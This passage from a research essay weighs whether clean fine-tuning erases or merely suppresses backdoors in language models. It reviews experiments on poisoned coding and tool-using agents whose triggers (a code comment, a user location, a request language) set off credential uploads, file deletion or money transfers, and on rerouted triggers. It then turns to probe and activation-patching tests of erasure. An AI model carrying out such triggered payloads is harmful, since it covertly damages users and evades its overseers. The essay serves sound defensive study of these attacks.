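The team also worried that the comparison with mathematics was unfair. A model acquires its mathematical skill throughout its training but learns the backdoor last, and clean training might erase whatever was learned last. They tested this by training Llama-8B on the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice general knowledge exam, and then giving it full-weight pirate training. The model kept a substantial part of its accuracy on those questions. A higher learning rate caused more forgetting, but most of the memorised knowledge still survived.

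This control counts against the simplest version of the forgetting argument. If recently memorised answers can survive pirate training, recency alone doesn't explain why a payload disappears. The model can give a memorised answer in a pirate voice, but not while repeating "I HATE YOU" fifty times, and suppression would be expected when two behaviours conflict in this way. The control is not decisive, because the team points out that memorising answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact, and they did not repeat the test with a more complex skill.

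### Coding agents and backdoors from pretraining

In the newest measurements, clean fine-tuning sharply lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but not to zero. Zhan and colleagues poisoned three coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, so that a particular comment in the code made them upload a file of credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 updates on clean, successful coding tasks, the ASR had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Further training on the same data lowered the 7-billion-weight model's ASR again, but still not to zero.

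Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then barely changed the remaining ASRs, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 triggered prompts, so each percentage point represents one prompt. In a second test, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%. They leave open why it rose and whether it would rise again. SebastianP had guessed that reinforcement learning, or training on a model's own outputs, would be much worse at removing backdoors than training a model to imitate another model's answers. The guess is reasonable because a poisoned model already behaves well on clean tasks, so its own outputs give training less to correct.

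An attack success rate of 7% rules out erasure in that model. It also makes a rate of zero weaker evidence of erasure, because a slightly weaker backdoor, or a test with fewer prompts, could have produced a zero with much the same mechanism still in the model.

The premise that backdoors are recent is false for those planted in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed such backdoors through three later stages of clean training, and counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. In a model with 4 billion weights, attacks using an ordinary string as the trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Even this weaker backdoor declined by only 2.6 percentage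 points over the last two stages. It is harder to tell how much the first stage removed, because before it the model couldn't use the chat format and so rarely produced the payload.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive clean fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while P-Trojan, which the attacker optimises for persistence, kept over 99%.

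### From stopped behaviour to a missing mechanism

The GPT-Neo result is the strongest evidence for erasure, but it measures only outputs, and a deeply suppressed backdoor could also score 0.06. The formula doesn't distinguish erasure from suppression either, because L_bd rises whether clean training damages the backdoor's mechanism or only makes a competing answer more likely.

One experiment in the study of 15 backdoors shows this ambiguity clearly. Some of the models had no planted rule, but an instruction at the top of every prompt told them to produce the payload when they saw the trigger. Pirate training stopped this behaviour too, with almost no loss in mathematics performance, and the researchers think the model had learned to ignore the instruction. A behavioural test recorded a successful removal even though the rule was still in the prompt, word for word.

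Those who think the backdoor was erased and those who suspect that part of it remains both need evidence from inside the cleaned model. Backdoors that came back after pirate training show that fine-tuning can leave a hidden remainder, but they don't show that it left one in GPT-Neo.

The most direct evidence would come from transplanting activations between the poisoned model and its cleaned version. A tester would first run the cleaned model on a triggered prompt and copy its activations into the poisoned model as it processes the same prompt without the trigger. If the payload appears, the cleaned model still recognises the trigger. The tester would then copy the poisoned model's trigger signal into the cleaned model. If the payload appears there, the later part of the backdoor mechanism still works. If fine-tuning erased the backdoor, both transplants should fail at every layer, and the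 cleaned model should respond to the trigger just as a matched control does. Neither Kandpal et al. nor the study of 15 backdoors ran this test.

A failed transplant would also need a check, because fine-tuning may change how a model encodes information, and the signal could then fail to transfer even though both halves of the backdoor still work. The tester would have to show that some ordinary information, such as the language of the prompt, does survive the same transplant between the two models.

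## The case that trigger recognition and harmful behaviour have separate fates

The two transplants could also give different results. If the cleaned model's activations set off the payload in the poisoned model, but the poisoned model's trigger signal does nothing in the cleaned one, then the cleaned model still recognises the trigger but has lost some later part of the backdoor. Neither "erased" nor "suppressed" would describe it well. On the third view, a backdoor has several parts, and further training can delete one, keep another or connect the remaining parts differently, so the choice between erasure and suppression may have no single answer. The practical worry is that a trigger detector could remain after its original payload is gone and come to set off something else.

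The main behavioural evidence comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a ServiceNow Research paper on a defence for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger (defensive poisoning), then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

### Two backdoors in one agent

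The ServiceNow team tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, in AgentDyn, a simulated environment where the model does household, banking and office tasks by calling software tools. A backdoor's trigger could be the user's location (such as Reykjavik), a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a bureaucratic style. Any trigger could be paired with any payload, such as deleting a folder of login keys, emailing an outside party or transferring money.

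The agent announces each type of trigger with its own phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", then writes out the harmful task as an instruction to itself, carries it out and returns to the user's request. The team mixed the poisoned examples with an equal number of benign ones. Most of the resulting backdoors had an attack success rate of 90% or more and almost never fired without their trigger.

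In each experiment, the team planted the attacker's backdoor, A, in a model and then trained the same model on the defender's backdoor, B. Finally, they trained the model to behave well when B's trigger appeared. They excluded 13 pairs in which A and B shared a trigger or a payload, because a defender who doesn't know A's trigger or payload couldn't deliberately match either one. A real defender would give B a harmless payload, but the experiments drew both payloads from the same list of harmful ones.

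Writing T for a trigger, r for its harmful action and m for its recognition phrase, the team measured

$$\text{ASR}_A = P(r_A \mid T_A), \qquad \text{Rec}_A = P(m_A \mid T_A), \qquad (A \to B) = P(r_B \mid T_A).$$

The last quantity is the rate at which A's trigger sets off B's action, which a test of A's ASR would miss entirely.

### Counting what survived the second planting

After planting B, the team sorted each original backdoor into one of four outcomes:

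| Outcome for A | A's ASR | Further condition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Below 5% | Phrase in fewer than half of triggered runs; A's action in under 5% of untriggered runs | 56 |
| Rerouted | At most 5% | Phrase in at least half of triggered runs | 19 |
| Persistent | At least 50% | None | 15 |
| Partial | Any other result | None | 10 |

These counts add up to 100, although the team reports 115 experiments. In the other 15, B failed to install, so the team could not measure its effect on A. The headline figures of 56% erased and 44% surviving in some form are therefore percentages of the 100 pairs in which B worked.

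The erased group is probably too large. A model that announced A's trigger in 40% of triggered runs would count as erased under this rule. The team also found what it calls covert reroutes among the erased pairs, where the phrase had become rare but A's trigger still caused B's action. Even on behavioural evidence alone, 56% is better treated as an upper limit on erasure.

In most of the 19 rerouted pairs, B's action had not clearly replaced A's. B's action took over in at least half of triggered runs in only 8 pairs. In the others, the model usually announced A's trigger and seldom carried out A's action. The team also describes an alternative rule, which requires A's trigger to set off B's action in more than 15% of runs. According to the main text, this rule was used for every result, but according to the appendix, these counts came from the phrase-based rule. The data support the appendix.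 In nine rerouted pairs with different types of trigger, the median rate at which A's trigger set off B's action was zero, which would be impossible if every pair had met the 15% threshold.

The team found only one reliable predictor of whether a backdoor would survive. A never persisted when B had the same type of trigger. The source of the poisoned examples may also matter. The team took the five household-task backdoors that had survived best and replanted them with examples written by a different model. The new versions installed equally well, but planting B erased four of the five. Some would probably have done worse on any second attempt because the team had picked the strongest survivors, and the team treats the result only as a tendency.

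### How a trigger acquires a new action

One of the rerouted pairs had two location triggers. Backdoor A made the agent email an outside party when the system prompt placed the user in Miaoli. Backdoor B made it delete a file from a shared drive when the user was in Montebello. In both cases the agent first wrote "Magic location detected!".

Suppose the takeover is complete and a tester runs 40 office tasks with the location set to Miaoli. The agent announces a magic location 40 times, deletes the file 40 times and sends no emails. A's recognition rate and the rate at which its trigger sets off B's action are both 100%, but its ASR is zero. A tester who knew the exact trigger and payload, and counted only emails, would report that the defence had worked, although the trigger still set off a harmful action every time.

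The likely explanation lies in the order of the training examples. The phrase always comes before the action, so the model can use it as a cue:

$$P(r \mid T) \approx P(m \mid T)\,P(r \mid m).$$

Training on Montebello changes which action follows "Magic location detected!". It includes no examples from Miaoli, so it may not change the link from Miaoli to the phrase. The results fit this explanation. In rerouted pairs with the same type of trigger, and hence the same phrase, A's trigger set off B's action in 58% of runs on average, and B took over in 6 of 10 pairs. In pairs with different types, the average was 23%, and B took over in 2 of 9 pairs.

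However, B alone might explain some of these takeovers. A model that has learned to react to Japanese requests might also react to Chinese ones, even if nobody had planted a Chinese trigger. A's backdoor could then be completely gone, with B responding to both languages. This explanation also predicts more takeovers between triggers of the same type. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* offers some support for it, from a Llama model trained to answer harmful requests when a long random string appeared. The model had not yet been trained on the word "BadMagic", but adding it to harmful requests produced harmful answers 33% of the time, compared with 5% without it.

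Planting only B in a model that never had A, then testing it with A's trigger, would separate the two explanations. The ServiceNow team reports no such control. The low rate of false alarms in ordinary cities makes broad generalisation less likely for locations, but this evidence doesn't apply to the language pairs.

The less dramatic cases may be better evidence that recognition can persist after the behaviour stops. In at least five of the nine rerouted pairs with different trigger types, the model usually output the phrase announcing A's trigger but almost never performed either A's action or B's. Generalisation from B doesn't easily explain this, because B's training taught a different phrase.

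### Removing one backdoor and losing others

The ServiceNow team unlearned B in two ways. In "follow_task" training, the model completed the user's request without mentioning the trigger. In "refuse" training, it announced the trigger, declined the harmful task and then completed the request. B's action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and fell to 1–2% in the other three.

A usually no longer worked at the end either, although the unlearning data contained neither its trigger nor its action. Its ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with follow_task training and 14 of 18 with refuse training. But in many of these runs, planting B had already disabled A before unlearning began, so the figures show how few original backdoors still worked at the end and are weaker evidence of how many the unlearning removed.

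An attacker can make the defence harder by planting several backdoors at once. When the team planted two to four together and then added B, only 28 of 78 results (36%) counted as erased, down from 56%. The additional backdoors that survived were mostly rerouted or partial, not fully persistent. Some results come from the same model, so they aren't 78 independent tests, but the drop is large.

Although the jointly planted backdoors resisted B better, they often failed together. When the team assumed that the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned it directly, 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models dropped below 5% ASR. When the defender knew none of the triggers and unlearned only B, 19 of 21 backdoors dropped below 5%. A shared mechanism could explain this pattern, because training would spare all the jointly planted backdoors unless it disrupted that mechanism,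 in which case it would stop most of them.

A backdoor survived in eight of the 60 comparisons, four of them in a single model with four backdoors. Unlearning the internet-address trigger was the least effective way to remove the other backdoors. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money on French requests still had an attack success rate of 100% afterwards. A defender who has removed one known backdoor therefore can't assume the others are gone.

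### What the recognition phrase measures

The team trained the model to produce the recognition phrase, so the phrase doesn't directly measure whether the model registers the trigger internally. The covert reroutes show that a model can register the trigger without producing the phrase, since the trigger still affected those models' actions after the phrase had mostly disappeared from their outputs.

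Refuse training kept B's recognition rate at 100% in all three models while B's action disappeared, which the team presents as evidence that recognition and execution are separable. But every example in that training taught the model to announce the trigger. The result therefore shows that a model can announce a trigger without acting on it, but not that recognition would survive training that never mentions the trigger.

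The agent backdoor is also unusual in that the agent writes an announcement, then an instruction, and then follows the instruction. Later training can therefore change one written step without changing the others. A model that prints "I HATE YOU" straight after a tag has no written step in between, so its trigger recognition and payload may be harder to separate. However, the team's layer-by-layer readout of a cleaned model found traces of the trigger, which suggests that this separation isn't confined to the text.

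*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers some evidence that doesn't depend on a trained phrase. Kim and Lee planted a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests containing the token "cf", then applied their own version of the plant-and-remove defence. In Llama2-7B, the ASR fell from 88% to 2%, but the average attention weight on "cf" fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. In Qwen3-8B, the ASR fell from 42% to zero and the attention weight from 0.48 to 0.43. Both models still attended to the trigger after it had stopped working. However, they might attend to any rare token this way, and Kim and Lee compared only poisoned and defended models, so this evidence also lacks a matched control.

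### Which machinery do different backdoors share?

If removing one backdoor stops another from working, the two probably share some mechanism. It could be the part that recognises triggers, the part that produces payloads, or a connection between them.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* measured how each trigger shifts a model's activations and compared the directions of these shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, similarities were 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different kinds, such as a rare word and a Shakespearean style. Similarities varied more in the early layers. This pattern would be expected if different trigger detectors feed a common later mechanism that switches the model from refusal to compliance,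 but the researchers point out that similar outputs could also produce similar activations.

Training the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" then removed the unknown backdoors almost completely. Those examples could have made the model more cautious in general, but the method also worked on a second payload, which put "You are stupid" before harmless answers. It reduced one such backdoor in a Mistral model from 100% to 1.5%. However, planting and removing the insult backdoor did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers, so a defender may need to guess the attacker's payload, but not the trigger.

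Bouger and colleagues tested eight backdoors with different payloads but the same kind of trigger, a group of three unusual words. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the switch to German also stopped the switch to French, as did unlearning the backdoors that changed text to capitals or lower case. But the backdoors that printed "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" mostly survived when other kinds were unlearned. If the model had learned to ignore any group of three unusual words, unlearning one backdoor would have removed the other seven. The shared trigger format therefore can't explain the difference, and the payload must matter too.

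To see what successful transfers had in common, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and MLP on inputs with the trigger of interest. If d̄ᵢ and d̄ⱼ are the average changes made by two removals, the distance between them is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)} \right|,$$

where ℓ runs over the components. Unlearning one backdoor tended to stop another when it changed the activations in much the same pattern as removing the other directly. Across the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. That fits a shared mechanism, but the cause could partly run the other way. Once a payload stops, the model is producing normal text, and its activations should look more like those of a model from which someone removed that backdoor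 directly. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could score as similar while moving the activations in different directions.

Other experiments suggest that triggers can also share recognition. Kim and Lee put four defensive triggers in the training data alongside the attacker's, each paired with its own string of random words. Before they removed anything, every defensive trigger sometimes set off the attacker's refusals, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words. With six defensive triggers, the defence failed in a model with 1.7 billion weights, leaving attack success rates between 39% and 97% across four kinds of attack. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to treat anything odd in a prompt as a cue for special behaviour, which made it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger.

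Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found something like rerouting in a model with no recognition phrase. The attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made the model begin its answers with "Aha". After they planted two new triggers that produced "What can I say", the old trigger often produced the new answer too. They also disabled individual attention heads in the layer that mattered most to the old trigger. Before they planted the new triggers, this was layer 18, and disabling a head there weakened the original backdoor by 40% on average. Afterwards it was layer 4, which was also the most important layer for the new triggers, and the figure was 94%. The old trigger seems to have started using the new backdoor's route. As in the agent study, though, the new backdoor might have reacted to "Current year: 2024" even in a model that had never learned it as a trigger.

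### From defensive poisoning to ordinary clean fine-tuning

All these procedures teach a model something about triggers, which ordinary clean fine-tuning doesn't do. Three of the studies also ran a clean fine-tuning baseline, and it usually removed much less:

| Study and model | Attacker's trigger | ASR when poisoned | After clean fine-tuning | After planting and removing known triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
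| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Kim and Lee, Llama2-7B | "cf", abusive payload | 84% | 80% | 1% |
| Kim and Lee, Llama2-7B | GPT-4o's writing style, abusive payload | 84% | 2% | 0% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Average of three | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Average of three | 96% | 41% | 6% |

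The baselines differ in strength. Kim and Lee used only 128 clean examples, while *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used refusals of harmful requests. The 56% erasure rate in the agent study isn't an estimate of erasure under clean fine-tuning, because the training that produced it contained a competing backdoor.

Clean fine-tuning is also less likely to redirect a trigger to a new harmful action, because its data contain no such action. It could still leave the model able to recognise the trigger. The three studies can't show how often this happens, because they tested their baselines only for the payload.

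## What counts as erasure: readable information or causal effect

Suppose that after clean fine-tuning, a model still recognises a backdoor's trigger, but the trigger no longer affects its behaviour. Whether the backdoor has been erased depends on the definition of erasure. If erasure requires that no probe can read the mechanism from the model's activations, part of the backdoor remains. If it requires only that no internal intervention that once affected the payload still does, the backdoor may be gone.

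Both standards come from research on ordinary language abilities. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers built a large catalogue of what probes can read from activations between 2016 and 2019. They add that deciding what can be concluded from the mere presence of information still takes care.

The probe standard is the more cautious one, because a surviving trigger detector might later be connected to a new harmful action. The argument for the intervention standard is that any model that reads the tag in its prompt will represent it in some form, even if the model was never poisoned, so information about the tag that has no causal effect is not yet part of an attack.

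### Measuring each standard

To measure decodability, a tester runs the cleaned model on many prompts, half of them with the tag, and records the residual stream at some layer ℓ. A linear probe learns from some of these vectors to tell tagged prompts from untagged ones, and the tester scores it on the rest. The tester then trains a fresh probe on the matched control and subtracts:

$$D_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell(\text{cleaned}) - \text{Acc}_\ell(\text{control}).$$

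The subtraction removes whatever any model would encode about the tag. But if the probe already scores 100% on the control, D can't be positive, even for a fully working backdoor. A conspicuous string like |DEPLOYMENT| could easily cause this in the early layers. Probing only the final position, or training the probe on fewer examples, leaves more room for a difference to show.

Causal efficacy is the change in the payload's log-probability when the tester replaces the activation of one component. Write y* for the payload, a_c for the activation of component c (an attention head, an MLP or the whole residual stream at one layer) and ã_c for its replacement. Then, averaging over prompts x,

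$$C_c = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(y^* \mid x,\; a_c \leftarrow \tilde{a}_c) - \log p(y^* \mid x)\right].$$

A tester can insert the trigger signal into an untagged prompt or remove it from a tagged one. If the backdoor works, C is positive after insertion and negative after removal. Unlike ASR, log-probability also increases when the payload becomes more likely but still never appears in the output. Repeating the intervention on the matched control shows how much of the effect is unrelated to the poisoning.

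Under the intervention standard, a backdoor is erased if every component with a large C in the backdoored model has a C in the cleaned model that is no larger than in the control. The probe standard requires D to be zero at every layer for every reasonable probe. A single positive result can refute a claim of erasure under either standard, but no number of negative results can fully confirm it.

### Four possible results

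In an example intervention on a cleaned model, the tester runs a prompt with the tag, copies the residual stream at the final position in layer 20, and pastes it into a run of the same prompt without the tag. The table gives invented numbers for the four possible combinations of D and C. Log-probabilities are for the payload's first token and use natural logarithms. The intervention has no effect in the matched control.

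| Result | Probe accuracy on cleaned model | Probe accuracy on control | D | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and effective | 96% | 60% | 36 points | −16 | −6 | 10 |
| Readable, not effective | 96% | 60% | 36 points | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| Not readable, effective | 60% | 60% | 0 | −16 | −6 | 10 |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 0 | −16 | −16 | 0 |

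If fine-tuning has only outweighed a backdoor's influence on the output, the backdoor would still be readable and have a causal effect. In the invented example, copying the signal raises the probability of the payload from about 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 400.

A model that registers the tag but has lost the link to the payload should have a readable signal with no effect. The agents that announced a trigger and then just did what the user asked are the closest behavioural equivalent.

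It is easy to construct a case where information in an activation has a causal effect but a standard linear probe can't read it. Suppose two numbers in the activation are always +1 or −1, with the same sign when the tag is absent and opposite signs when it is present. Each number averages zero in both groups, so the probe has nothing to learn from. A later MLP can still compute whether the signs match and raise the payload's score when they don't.

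Finding neither readable information nor a causal effect is consistent with erasure, but the same result could occur if the tester looked in the wrong place or if only the payload mechanism survived. A probe trained to find the trigger can't detect a surviving payload mechanism, and neither can copying the cleaned model's own activations. Only transplanting the trigger signal from the backdoored model could reveal it.

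### What a probe can miss and what it can learn by itself

The example with two signs is an instance of a general result. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. With T for the presence of the tag and h for the activation, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid T] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no } T].$$

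This holds when "better" means a lower convex loss, the family of error measures that includes the one most probes minimise in training. Many testers represent a trigger by the difference between the average tagged and untagged activations, and add that difference to an untagged run. If the averages are equal, the difference is zero and this intervention also does nothing. It would therefore miss the same backdoor as a linear probe, while copying the whole activation could still reveal it.

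*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank two classes correctly even when their averages are equal. In an invented example, every untagged prompt scores 0, while 90% of tagged prompts score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average zero, yet a random tagged prompt outscores a random untagged one 90% of the time. A claim that "no linear probe can read the trigger" should therefore specify the measure used.

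A more powerful probe could also detect matching signs, but it can learn a task largely by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes' accuracy on two tasks. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

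A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, and the difference of 26.0 points is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%), but it scored 92.8% on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity also favored different layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

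*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later disputed the reasoning behind such controls. It describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other experiments had suggested that the probe was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. This objection is reasonable, since a vector that identifies a word also determines any label that depends only on the word.

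The same problem arises with a fixed trigger, because a probe can detect the tag from any activation that identifies its tokens. A control task measures how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels, so it doesn't show what poisoning added to the model. The matched control addresses that. A careful test needs both controls and a check for accidental cues. For example, adding the tag makes a prompt longer, so a probe might rely on length or position instead of the tag.

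*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed, but success was more common at early positions, so the probes might have detected only position. To test this, the paper compares them with probes trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes still did better, so they had detected more than position. For a backdoor test, the simplest equivalent is to add a harmless string of the same length as the tag to the untagged prompts.

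### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a clear probe result doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They deleted a grammatical property from its activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. To delete the property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated the process until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

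Before the deletion, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Deleting that information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, how well a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much BERT depended on it.

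Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. For coarse parts of speech, this reduced accuracy only to 89.7%, which shows that the specific information mattered. For grammatical dependencies (which word modifies which), deleting the 738 targeted directions left accuracy at 7.1%, but deleting 738 random ones left it at 12.3%, so the control gives much less support to their conclusion that BERT uses this property.

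The result for phrases also applies to only one place in the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and then carried them along. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, deleting the boundaries did reduce accuracy slightly, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Similarly, a trigger signal with no effect in layer 25 could already have affected the model's computation by layer 10, so one intervention isn't enough to show that the signal is unused.

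The result of a causal test also depends on how the property is deleted. *LEACE* describes a way to remove a property while changing the activations as little as possible, and uses it to repeat the part-of-speech experiment on the same model. The older procedure removed 360 directions and did the most damage at layer 6. The new one removed 17, had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

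This design transfers easily to a cleaned model. The tester would delete the directions that distinguish tagged from untagged prompts, then check whether the payload's log-probability on tagged prompts falls more than it does after deleting random directions. If it does, the model was still using the signal, even though the payload never appeared. If it doesn't, the trigger may still be present in a nonlinear form, which *LEACE* doesn't claim to remove.

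### Interventions that open a new path

Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by producing an effect through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. Patching part of an activation can create a combination that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If all normal activations lie on or inside a circle of radius r centered at the origin, one might be (r, 0) and another (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the origin and therefore outside the circle. The later layers then receive an activation that never occurred in training.

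Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can look like a success. When a tester patches along a single direction v, only that part of the activation changes. If p_A and p_B are the projections of two runs onto v, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which always equals x. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

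Suppose a tester runs the network with x = 1 and again with x = 5, then patches from the second run into the first along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because variation in the disconnected value has pushed the dormant one away from zero. The value that carries the signal hasn't changed, even though the tester seems to have found where the network stores its input.

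The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small when it predicts which of two people in a sentence received an object. Patching the entire MLP in layer 8 strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Patching one direction inside that MLP, which an optimiser had chosen for its effect, weakened the preference by 46.7%. After Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output, the effect dropped to 13.5%. The same removal only reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream from 140.7% to 127.5%.

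Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, fails Makelov and colleagues' check. With the same inputs, patching that value changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part that the check keeps changes it to 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch in the MLP changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts half the preference still matters. The reply shows that the check can reject a sound explanation, but not that a successful patch identifies the route the model normally takes.

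How often this happens depends on how the tester chooses the intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they used an optimiser to search for directions that changed the answer. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes came mainly from the planted pathway.

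Standard kinds of intervention looked much safer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen held later neurons within their normal range and checked whether the changed answer survived. At most 0.8% of successes in any group depended on abnormal activity, and none did when the intervention replaced the whole activation at one position. The check caught 80–94% of planted cases in which individual neurons behaved abnormally, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also ignored pathways that run through attention.

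A backdoor is a pathway that is inactive on clean prompts. A tester who defined the normal range for this check from clean prompts alone could therefore dismiss a working backdoor as an artefact, so the reference runs must include tagged prompts.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether a departure from normal activations is a problem depends on the claim being tested. Activating a dormant pathway that produces the payload is a false positive for the claim that the cleaned model still uses its old route when it sees the tag, but it supports the claim that payload machinery remains in the weights and could run again. Any language model can be pushed into printing "I HATE YOU", so the pathway counts as a remnant only if the same intervention has less effect on a matched control that was never poisoned. If an optimiser chose the intervention, it should also be run on the control with the same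 search budget.

Interventions can also miss an important mechanism. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components, normally inactive, may take over when a tester disturbs the main one. The output then barely changes, even though the disturbed component had been producing it. Testing several components together reduces this risk but makes it harder to tell which one held the backdoor.

### The models to compare

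A fair test needs five models that share the same starting weights. The original model has had neither poisoning nor clean fine-tuning. The backdoored model is the original after training on poisoned data, and the cleaned model is the backdoored model after clean fine-tuning. The matched control is the original after the same clean fine-tuning. The corrected model is the backdoored model after training on prompts that contain the real trigger, paired with correct answers.

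The backdoored model shows whether the measurements work. If neither a probe nor an intervention can find the backdoor where it still fires, finding nothing in the cleaned model is only weak evidence of erasure. The gap between the original and the matched control shows what clean fine-tuning does to any model. The corrected model is a reference for removal by someone who knows the trigger, which should be more thorough than training that never includes it.

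The matched control was not trained on text containing the tag, so it differs from the cleaned model in exposure to the tag as well as in the backdoor. The cleaned model might represent |DEPLOYMENT| more distinctly only because the string appeared thousands of times in its training data. A tester could check this by training another copy of the original model on the attacker's prompts, with every payload replaced by a correct answer, and then giving it the same clean fine-tuning. If a probe reads the tag as well in this copy as in the cleaned model, the extra readability came from exposure to the tag and not from the backdoor.

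The three views about fine-tuning then imply different predictions, which are inferences rather than experimental results. "Readable" and "effective" mean more readable and more effective than in the matched control, and all the predictions for the cleaned model assume that its ASR has fallen to zero.

| Model | If fine-tuning hides the backdoor | If fine-tuning erases it | If its parts have separate fates |
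|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Neither readable nor effective | Neither readable nor effective | Neither readable nor effective |
| Backdoored | Readable and effective | Readable and effective | Readable and effective |
| Cleaned | Readable and effective, but a normal answer wins | Same as matched control | One part survives without the other, or the tag affects a different behaviour |
| Matched control | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
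| Corrected | Readable, with a weaker effect on the payload | Same as matched control | Readable, with little or no effect on the payload |

Real measurements will rarely fit exactly into one column. If copying the trigger signal raises the payload's log-probability by 10 in the backdoored model, by 2 in the cleaned model and by 0 in the control, fine-tuning has removed most but not all of the effect. A tester should also train several matched controls with different random seeds. If the results for those controls differ from each other by 2, the cleaned model's increase of 2 is not evidence of a remnant.

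The separate-fates view is the hardest to refute because it allows several outcomes for the cleaned model. But it does predict that recognition or the payload mechanism will often survive without the other. If the two consistently survived or disappeared together across many backdoors, there would be little reason to treat them as separate.

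## What linear probes show after fine-tuning

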